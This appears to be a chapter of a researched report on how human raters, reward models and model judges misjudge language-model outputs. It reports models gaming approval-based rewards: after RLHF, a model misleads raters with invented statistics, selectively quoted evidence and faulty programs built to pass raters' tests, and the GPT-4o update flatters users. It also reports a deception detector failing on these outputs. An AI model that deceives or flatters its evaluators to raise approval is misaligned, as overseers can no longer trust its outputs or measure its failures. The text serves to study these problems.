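Researchers first measured a related problem, over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage of training at which a higher score from the reward model means a lower true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more ratings than they could afford from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and selected answers that the smaller models scored highly.

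One way to select is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. If d measures how far this selection moves the outputs from the model's usual ones, the true score follows a simple curve:

true score = d × (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among about 22,000 lowers the true score to 0.75, even though the reward model's score is higher. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall in the true score. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores.

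Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall in the true score. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors were independent, and both the errors and the true scores were normally distributed, the true score would rise more slowly than expected but never drop. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that other researchers have since found the same fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

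The stand-in rater in this experiment was right by definition, so over-optimisation is only a gap between the reward model's estimate and the rating. Errors in the ratings themselves are harder for a developer to notice. An early summarising system trained on an automatic metric produced barely readable summaries, and anyone who looked at them could see the problem. When a model exploits the raters' weaknesses, a developer who reads a few outputs may be misled as well.

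The training score won't reveal the problem either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted half of the preferences used to train a reward model. Unsurprisingly, choosing answers with this model was no better than choosing at random. But its scores still rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving. Wu also secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps, so asking raters to confirm their choices probably wouldn't catch many mistakes.

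### An experiment with real raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval produces outputs that mislead people as well as reward models. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare what raters approved with what was correct.

The first task was reading comprehension. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer. The second task was programming. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

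Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in this task and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, there weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers observed how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule matched human verdicts (correlation 0.59) about as well as people's verdicts matched one another (0.63).

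The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each question, and the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. On 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had produced them.

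The next table shows the change in approval in percentage points, and the error rate and false acceptance rate before and after training. The error rate is the share of all outputs that the raters misjudged. The false acceptance rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Approval | Raters' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
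| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. A developer who saw only the approval figures would have reported an improvement in all three cases. With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

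We can also estimate how many of the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. Approving a wrong output raises both the approval rate and the raters' error rate, while approving a correct one raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. If correctness stayed the same, the increase in approved wrong outputs is half the sum of the increases in approval rate and error rate. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 points, so practically all the extra approvals went to faulty programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points by which approvals rose. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approvals of right ones fell by 4.8.

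Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters can't account for the increase. They weren't trying less hard, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The time limit probably affected the readers a great deal. Reading 5,000 tokens in three minutes requires a speed of more than 1,200 words a minute, about five times normal. They had to skim, and probably relied heavily on the model's argument to decide where to look. The experiment measured hurried raters, but most people who rate chatbot answers are also in a hurry.

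### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before training, the model's arguments often revealed its mistakes. In one case it began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, and the rater noticed. After training, its arguments defended the same answer throughout. It also invented more convincing evidence. It supported one wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which the rater cited as the reason for agreeing. Some arguments used real quotations from the passage, selected to support the wrong answer, so even a rater who checked them could be misled.

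The faulty programs changed in a similar way. Before training, they typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five tests the rater tried. In one example, the rater caught the faulty program from before training, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the one from after training, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, so raters relied more on running tests, and the faulty programs now did well on those tests.

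The reward seems to have caused much of this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the same models only for correct outputs, correctness improved and the false acceptance rate rose much less. On the reading task, this reward did not depend on how well the model argued, and raters often said they were unsure.

The researchers also tried an automatic detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the faulty programs from this experiment.

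### The model hadn't read the story

Wen and colleagues presented their procedure as ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found the reading task very unusual. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. It could not check which answer was right, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

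During training, the model saw only the first few hundred tokens of the story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. GPT-4o may have misjudged some of them, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story. When the critics ran the original code themselves, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time and then argued for it.

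In terms of the opening example, the experiment had removed the option of correcting a wrong answer, which left persuasion as almost the only way to raise the score.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. This time accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72% (an appendix gives 36% to 70%). In the original run, accuracy had stayed at around 50%.

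The critics also tried the newer model and prompts with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the full story to improve. In their rerun of the original experiment, the reward had risen while accuracy fell, but that didn't happen here. The pattern therefore also depended on the older model or its prompts, and they didn't test which.

The programming task had milder flaws. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model's programs couldn't exceed 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, in which case training on approval contributed less to the loss of readability than Wen and colleagues thought.

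The critique leaves much of the original work untested. Chandna and colleagues didn't show any outputs to human raters, retrain with the task-specific reward, or repeat the programming training. Each run with full stories used eight expensive processors for about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They accept the general argument that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and consider the risk plausible for future models. But they doubt that this experiment shows how large the effect is in normal training.

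The original team stood by its work, replying that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and do cut them short, even if the leading laboratories don't. It said it had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. It called the deception unintended because it had not rewarded the model for deceiving anyone or prompted it to do so, and because it considered the flaws in the reward different enough from the human raters' weaknesses. It acknowledged that people could disagree about where to draw that line.

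### What survives the critique

The human results still hold, within limits. The critics found faults in how the model was trained, not in how people judged its answers, and the raters did have the full story to read. Wen and colleagues showed that when a reward can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, training on it can make a model's mistakes much more convincing to people trying to catch them.

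The evidence no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has an effect this large, at least for the reading task. The original team's defence of withholding the story from the reward model has some merit, because raters often can't check everything. But the team's raters could search the passage, which the reward model couldn't do. The paper also described the training as standard without mentioning the missing story, so readers couldn't judge whether the comparison was fair.

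The programming result is more credible. Running two tests is a weak check, but it depends on what the program does rather than how it reads, and raters did check programs in much this way. Even the critics would be somewhat surprised if the shortened text explained most of the effect, but testing this still requires repeating the training without the length limits.

The corrected run also leaves this section's question partly open, because it measured only accuracy. A model can be right more often while its remaining mistakes become harder to catch. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected run, but the false acceptance rate still rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original one. Out of 100 answers, raters would accept about 24 wrong ones before training and 20 after it. Being misled less often overall might be a good trade for someone using the model, but it would be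 a serious problem for someone using the raters to measure its failures, because the raters would catch only 30% of the wrong answers instead of 53%.

Nobody has shown the corrected model's wrong answers to raters, so we don't know whether this happens. The experiment would be fairly cheap compared with the training, and it would settle more of the dispute than further argument about which setups are realistic.

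### ChatGPT learns to flatter

A commercial product gives some evidence from outside the laboratory. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

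OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that its changes had weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Outsiders can't easily verify OpenAI's diagnosis without access to the training, but it fits the argument well, since a user who has just described a bad plan may well click thumbs-up when the model praises it.

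*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the episode, reports that before release some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI had asked them to look at tone and style, without specifically mentioning sycophancy. Its automated evaluations showed no problems. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, users responded well to the new version, and OpenAI released it.

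The A/B tests were a poor check for flattery because they relied on much the same judgement as the new reward. If users like flattery in the moment, training on their clicks will teach the model to flatter, and their reactions in the test will then make the new model look better. The expert testers were few and their complaint was vague, but they were less likely to make the same error because they weren't judging answers to their own personal questions.

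Users eventually complained about an update that users had also approved, perhaps because the two judgements covered different things. A compliment can be pleasant in a single answer but irritating, or worrying, when every answer contains one. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), supports this explanation. In it, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

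OpenAI said it would change its training methods and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. According to the journalist Carl Franzen, behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, and OpenAI acknowledged that numbers alone aren't always the best guide and that trained testers' impressions should count too.

The episode shows that training on approval can produce a fault that measuring approval doesn't detect. It is weaker evidence that outputs become harder to judge in general, since the public noticed this fault within days. Flattery is easy to recognise once someone points it out, but a tendency to leave out inconvenient facts could have won just as many clicks without causing any complaints.

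Experiments have found less obvious forms of misleading language rising along with approval. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its responses in one set of tests received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark about selling products, the model also made more unsupported claims, used more empty rhetoric and vague "weasel words", and more often misled with literally true statements (paltering). On political questions the increases were smaller, about 10% for weasel words and 4% for paltering. This doesn't prove that the misleading phrases earned the higher ratings, because training will have changed much else in the responses. But the ratings alone would not have revealed the increase in misleading language.

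### Users and paid raters

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has already misled people in real products, but with good reason they consider training on paid raters' feedback importantly different.

A paid rater usually judges an answer to somebody else's question, so praise for the questioner's business plan doesn't flatter the rater, who may find it silly. The developer can also give paid raters instructions, examples and time, pay them for accuracy and remove careless raters, none of which is possible with a thumbs-up button. Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and kept 35 after a training phase, partly to exclude those who simply agreed with the model.

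Users have the advantage of knowing what they wanted, and they may find out later whether the advice worked. But a click straight after the answer records almost none of that, and only some users click. A developer who asked a week later whether the advice had helped would learn something quite different.

We should therefore expect flattery to distort mainly users' feedback, while confident but wrong arguments can persuade both users and paid raters. The evidence on whether flattery sways paid raters is less clear. Wen and colleagues list sycophantic answers among the flawed ones that raters tend to approve, citing a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. But they also point out that in the part of that study with human subjects, the researchers had explicitly told the model to deceive people. That part is evidence that people can fall for sycophantic answers, but not that ordinary training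 produces them.

Many real datasets don't fit neatly into either group. Chatbot Arena's voters ask their own questions and aren't trained as raters, so their votes resemble users' feedback. Wen's second reward model was trained on those votes, and Chandna and colleagues used the same model in their corrected run. Their result is therefore mildly encouraging about users' feedback too, at least when a question has a right answer and the reward model is given the document that contains it.

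### Tuning for a leaderboard

Companies can also select for approval without further training, by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one people like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let some companies test versions privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The Llama 4 score Meta advertised belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the version people could download.

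This is the same procedure as choosing the best of n answers, but with whole models. Some of the winner's advantage is luck. If all 27 versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value on average. That advantage disappears if the company has to test the winner again on new votes.

One version might also be chattier, more enthusiastic or quicker to agree than the others without being more accurate. If voters like that manner, this version will tend to win, and new votes won't remove its advantage. Style control wouldn't correct for enthusiasm or agreement.

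If a company publishes a score for one version and releases another, the score is for a model the public can't use. Arena can fix this by requiring the two versions to be the same. It can also reduce the effect of luck on scores by limiting private tests or making companies publish all the results. But a company could still build its public model around what voters like, and the more closely it did so, the less anyone could learn from a high score about the model's other qualities.

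## Do experts, more time or better instructions repair the judgement?

A rater who approves a wrong answer may have skimmed it or not known enough to spot the mistake. A careful rater who knows the subject may still approve a shallow answer because they like its familiar phrasing. Extra time could help the rater who skims, but it won't help one who lacks the knowledge unless they can look it up. A rater who likes the phrasing may like it just as much on a second reading. Whether a repair works therefore depends on the cause, and few experiments separate carelessness, ignorance and a shared taste for familiar phrasing.

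### Short training

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a few minutes of training helps people recognise machine-written text. Each crowd worker read five short passages (stories, news articles or recipes) and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. Workers were right 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was the newer GPT-3.

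The researchers then trained new groups of workers in three ways. Some read advice to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Others practised on three passages and saw the right answer, with an explanation, after each guess. The rest practised on pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by a machine, that began from the same prompt. Accuracy on GPT-3's text was 52% with the advice, 55% with single practice passages and 53% with pairs. The 55% was a statistically significant improvement when the results for all the texts were combined, but not for stories, news or recipes separately.

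Practice on single passages changed what workers paid attention to. The share of their reasons that concerned a passage's content rose from 25% to 50%. They also became more confident, with "definitely" answers rising from about 50% to 65%, but their accuracy rose by only five points. Agreement between workers stayed low, and the groups that agreed more weren't more accurate. A developer who judged the training by the workers' confidence, or by how sensible their reasons sounded, would have overestimated its effect.

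### Frequent users of language models

Four years later, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found people who could do this task almost perfectly. They began with five freelancers, who read 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four of the five rarely or never used language models for writing. On average, these four labelled 57% of the GPT-4o articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written, so they were practically guessing, although they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5. The fifth edited machine-written text every day and made hardly any mistakes.

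The researchers recruited four more people with similar experience, and all four did well. On 300 articles, some written by people and the rest by several models, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong once. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. They had learned which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", whereas the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. The inexperienced readers also took correct grammar as a sign of human writing, although people made more grammatical errors than the models did.

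This doesn't prove that practice created the skill, because people who notice such patterns may be more likely to get editing work. The comparison with Clark's workers is also imperfect, since the frequent users read longer texts, earned more and had to write a paragraph explaining each decision. But it suggests that people can learn the skill through months of experience, though not from three practice passages.

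The skill can also go out of date. One of the five experts identified between 87% and 100% of the machine's articles in the first three rounds. When the articles came from a newer model, o1-pro, this reader identified 5 out of 30, and none once the model had instructions to sound more human. The reader had relied too heavily on informal writing as a sign of a human author. The other four experts kept the majority vote accurate, but a developer who depended on one expert might not have noticed the failure.

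Recognising a machine's writing is a different task from judging its quality. Suppose a model answers a medical question twice, giving the right dose once and the wrong dose once, and both answers contain "crucial" and end on a vaguely hopeful note. A frequent user could identify both as machine-written and still not know which dose is safe. Recognition might also make quality ratings less accurate, because readers give lower ratings to text they believe an AI wrote. Hiding the author's name won't prevent this if they can tell from the prose.

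Frequent users may still help detect sameness, because they have read a lot of machine-written text. They mentioned originality, among other qualities, in their explanations. But Russell and colleagues didn't ask them to rate quality, so we don't know whether they would have given text with stock phrases lower ratings.

### What subject experts add

Medical and technical answers need raters who know the subject, and professionals now take part in many evaluations. *GDPval* (2025), for example, compares models' work on economically valuable tasks with that of industry experts. But experts don't always agree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines doctors' disagreements on HealthBench, a test of language models on health.

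In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees of expert reviewers judge the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each picked a quarter at random would disagree on 37.5% of the papers (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

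Kirgis and colleagues wanted a better test of whether AI agents can do research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote. They gave one agent's paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and were confident in both verdicts.

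These reviewers had worked on the same question for months, and in-depth grading takes days. They could compare the agent's choices with their own attempts and with earlier research they knew. An ordinary conference reviewer may have a few hours and little experience with the question, and NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the problem, called that conclusion "a huge leap", but a reviewer new to the problem might accept it as a careful negative result.

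The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections but listed the serious ones among lots of minor ones. The human experts were better at deciding which problems mattered.

The experiment has limits as a test of expert judgement. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers were also co-authors of the study and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Since both papers failed, we can't tell how often such reviewers would reject a good one. They also complained that the agents' prose was dense and heavily hedged, even after the researchers had asked for a more readable version, so the experiment didn't test whether polished writing would lead experts to accept a paper with weak content.

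Deep knowledge of a question is probably the best remedy for ignorance, but it is expensive and few people have it. It also doesn't guarantee that judgements will be stable. The writing-programme readers described earlier reversed their preference once a model had learned an author's style, and researchers' ratings of new ideas have changed after other people carried out the ideas.

### Time and money

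The ideal experiment on time would have people judge the same answers with and without a time limit. Wen and colleagues' reading task allows only a rough comparison between raters who had a time limit and readers who did not. The raters misjudged about 40% of the model's answers even before the model was trained on approval. The readers' accuracy is unknown because their verdicts were the answer key. The tasks also differed, since the readers answered questions themselves while the raters checked a model's argument.

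*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compared people who read 100 pairs of chatbot answers with people who heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. Listeners had to play each answer to the end, and spent an average of 136 seconds on each pair, compared with 79 for readers. Both groups rated longer answers higher, but the effect of length was about a quarter smaller for listeners. The extra time may not be the reason for this difference, because listening differs from reading in more than speed.

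Both groups also got faster as they worked through their 20 pairs, while their average ratings stayed the same. Broukhim and colleagues interpret this as growing efficiency rather than falling effort. They may be right, but an average can stay the same while individual ratings become less accurate, and there was no answer key to check the ratings against.

Paying for accuracy gives raters a reason to use the time they have. Raters in Wen's experiment could earn a bonus for accuracy, but they still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. Every group was offered the bonus, so we can't tell how much worse raters would have done without it. Clark and colleagues paid raters more for the longer kinds of rater training, but only to compensate them for the extra reading, not to reward correct answers.

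A bonus also requires someone to know which verdicts are correct. If a developer has no answer key and pays raters for matching the majority, the bonus can reinforce their shared errors. In the invented example of shallow answers, a large panel nearly always passes the polished ones. A rater who notices that a polished answer is shallow would lose the bonus by reporting it, so a rater who wanted the money would learn to predict which flaws the others will miss.

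### Asking for reasons

Another common suggestion is to have raters explain their choices, which might make them think harder or expose bad reasons. Wu's experiment suggests that these explanations may reveal less than hoped. Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs of answers and chose the answer they thought was better in each. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked why they preferred it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps.

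One participant had chosen an answer explaining that people linked Lucifer with Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The swapped answer said that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Not every explanation was invented this way. Wu used language models to trace the content of the explanations and checked the results by hand. About 21% drew on the swapped answer, but 34.5% still matched the answer the person had chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to trace. Some people therefore remembered their reasons without noticing or reporting the swap. The page showed only one answer, with no label such as A or B, which made swaps harder to spot than on a site that keeps both answers visible.

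An unnoticed swap shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of the rater's reason for choosing, though it doesn't show that the original choice was wrong. Explanations may still be useful if a developer checks the facts in them, such as a particular error the rater cites in the answer.

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models by randomly swapping some of the recorded choices before training on them. The usual check on a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. With 20% of the labels swapped, the accuracy of the smaller of two reward models fell by only 2.5 percentage points. But its average margin, the gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers, had already halved with about 16% swapped. The larger model's margin halved at about 33%.

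The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the two measures can diverge. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which gives a score difference of ln 9, or 2.20. If 20% of the labels are swapped at random, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded choices, and the difference drops to 1.05. A still has the higher score, so accuracy on this pair doesn't change, but the extra reward for producing A instead of B falls by more than half.

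Raters' random mistakes may also bias a reward model towards long answers, even though such mistakes would cancel out in an average. As Wu swapped more labels, the correlation between answer length and the smaller reward model's score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. More careful raters would therefore help here.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

Some ratings may not reflect any settled opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies a finding from political surveys, that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse called these answers non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people answered the same question quite differently when asked again.

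Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar cases in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations with human ratings, and found 44 in which one person had rated exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions describe only ratings the researchers had picked for being inconsistent, and the classification relies on their own reading of each case.

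Attention checks don't solve this, because the inconsistencies also appeared among raters who passed them. Adding raters makes the average steadier, but the average may still depend on how the developer presents the answers. In Broukhim's experiment, panels of about nine people gave fairly reliable average ratings, yet the panel that read the answers and the panel that listened to them agreed on the better answer for only 53 of the 100 pairs. Many of the 100 pairs were close, and the panels agreed more often when they had a clear favourite.

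Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Give raters an "unsure" option and don't penalise them for using it.
- Repeat about 5% of the items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, to find people who answer inconsistently.
- Ask about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately instead of asking for one overall score.
- Set realistic time limits, and avoid pay schemes that punish careful raters.

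The researchers haven't shown that these recommendations produce better models. An "unsure" option depends on people knowing when they are unsure, and Russell's inexperienced readers were confident while practically guessing. Asking separate questions doesn't remove the influence of tone either, since Hosking's raters still missed errors in assertive answers.

Repeated items can identify erratic raters, but not those who make the same mistake every time, such as someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "long". Removing inconsistent raters can also change the results in ways that are hard to interpret. In a second dataset, where people scored how harmful requests were, the more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher, and removing the others reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The consistent raters may have had better judgement, but a person who scores nearly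 everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the difference.

### Which faults remain

The table gives the likely effect of each repair, judging from this evidence.

| Repair | Carelessness | Ignorance | Shared taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief training | Directs attention, with small gains | Only on points the training covers | Perhaps, if it names the feature to ignore |
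| Subject experts | Only if they also have time | Yes | Only if their taste differs from other raters' |
| More time, or pay for accuracy | Yes | Only if raters can look up the answer | Unlikely |
| Written reasons | Perhaps | Only if someone checks the facts in them | Unlikely |
| Repeated items | Finds erratic raters | Finds some guessing | No |
| An "unsure" option | Little | Only if raters know they are guessing | No |

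Correcting raters' carelessness and ignorance may make their shared taste harder to notice. Suppose raters miss 60 of every 100 shallow answers: 25 because they skim, 20 because they don't know the subject, and 15 because they all like the way those answers are written. With enough time and expertise, they catch the 45 in the first two groups, and the detection rate rises from 40% to 85%. They also agree with one another more, because the only shallow answers they still miss are ones they all like.

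If the developer then trains a model on these better ratings, shallow answers will win approval mainly by being written in the style everyone likes. Once 60 of every 100 shallow answers are written that way, the detection rate falls back to 40%, even though the raters are still careful and well informed.

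## Can another model stand in for the rater, or help one?

If careful, well-informed raters still pass shallow answers because they like the style, a developer may want to use a language model as the judge instead. A model doesn't get tired, and it costs little enough to run on every output. It has no stake in the answer and never talks to the raters, but it isn't fully independent. It learned from much the same text as the model it judges, and developers have usually tuned it on human ratings. They also check it by its agreement with people, which favours judges that repeat people's mistakes.

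In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training methods, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe reward models as a way of turning human judgements into a reusable evaluator. Reuse saves rating effort, but it also spreads the raters' errors. If a rater has a blind spot, a model trained on their ratings can repeat it across millions of answers the rater never read. Yang and colleagues warn that correlated errors become a bigger risk as feedback depends less on independent evidence.

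### A liking for predictable text

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how much model judges favour their own answers. Eight models judged pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that people had already voted on. When a pair included one of GPT-4's own answers, GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its answer but only 42.5% of the votes for the other answer. The difference, 0.52, is the paper's measure of GPT-4's self-preference.

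This measure treats the human votes as correct. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so mistakes could make up a large share of the few votes for the rival. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 95% of pairs, and 10% of votes are wrong at random. The rival then gets 14% of the votes, but only about a third of those are correct. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes for the rival, so it would have a "self-preference" of 0.67 without any bias. GPT-4 may well have favoured its own answers, but we can't tell from the 0.52 by how much.

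Wataoka and colleagues then looked for a cause. They suspected that judges favour answers with low perplexity, meaning answers the judge can easily predict. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity, so favouring such answers would look like self-preference. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available, so they tested six open models. Four of the six favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, and for most of the six, whether the judge had written the answer itself made little difference. Newer Llama models also favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did.

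Human raters seem to have some typicality bias too, so replacing them with judges like these could make the problem worse. But the comparison depends on the human votes. If predictable answers are often better and people vote carelessly, a more consistent judge would choose predictable answers more often than people do, even if it had no such bias.

An experiment with images avoids this difficulty, because the right answer doesn't depend on votes. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, paired correct images of unusual things with incorrect images of typical ones. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach, and the incorrect one shows a cat with an error in the branch. Widely used automatic metrics, including model judges, often scored the typical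 image at least as high as the correct one. Human raters followed the prompt more closely, so a developer would have done better to keep them for this task.

### Shared mistakes

A judge can also favour a model because the two make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

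To compare models more generally, the researchers needed a measure of similarity that accounts for accuracy, because two accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. They started from this formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they agree on 91%, they exceed the expected agreement by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gives to every option.

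All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. After adjusting for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. This can happen without any preference for familiar style, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answers and will tend to accept the mistakes it would make itself. A judge from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes.

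Such judges may be getting harder to find. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones shared more mistakes with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The overlap that Hossain and colleagues later found among three leading models fits this pattern. These are correlations on multiple-choice questions, and nobody has made a judge less similar to the models it marks without changing its ability.

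Picking the judge that best matches people may not remove a shared bias either. In the study of YouTube replies described earlier, most of the 20 combinations of model and prompt matched the human coders about 85% of the time. On about 20% of the replies, at least eight of the 20 disagreed with the coders. If their mistakes were unrelated, this would happen on fewer than 1%.

Stolwijk and colleagues also used the labels to test whether replies to satirical videos are more rational than replies to other videos. The human coders' labels showed no clear difference, but in all the models' labels, replies to satire were more rational. The combinations that scored better on a standard measure of agreement with the coders tended to give results further from the coders' result on this question. Choosing the best-scoring judge could therefore have taken a researcher further from the human result,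 although the coders may have had biases too.

### Does training give a judge its taste?

Training makes models write more predictably, as described earlier, and it might also teach them to rate predictable writing more highly. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on 7-billion-parameter models from OLMo-2 and Zephyr, the two families whose stories they had measured. They used the model from each stage of training as a judge. Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories from the other family, and the researchers recorded how likely it was to call each story better. They showed every pair in both orders and adjusted for length.

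Training hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. The best estimates are that it raised a judge's chance of choosing the more predictable story by less than one percentage point, if at all, though the data are compatible with a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

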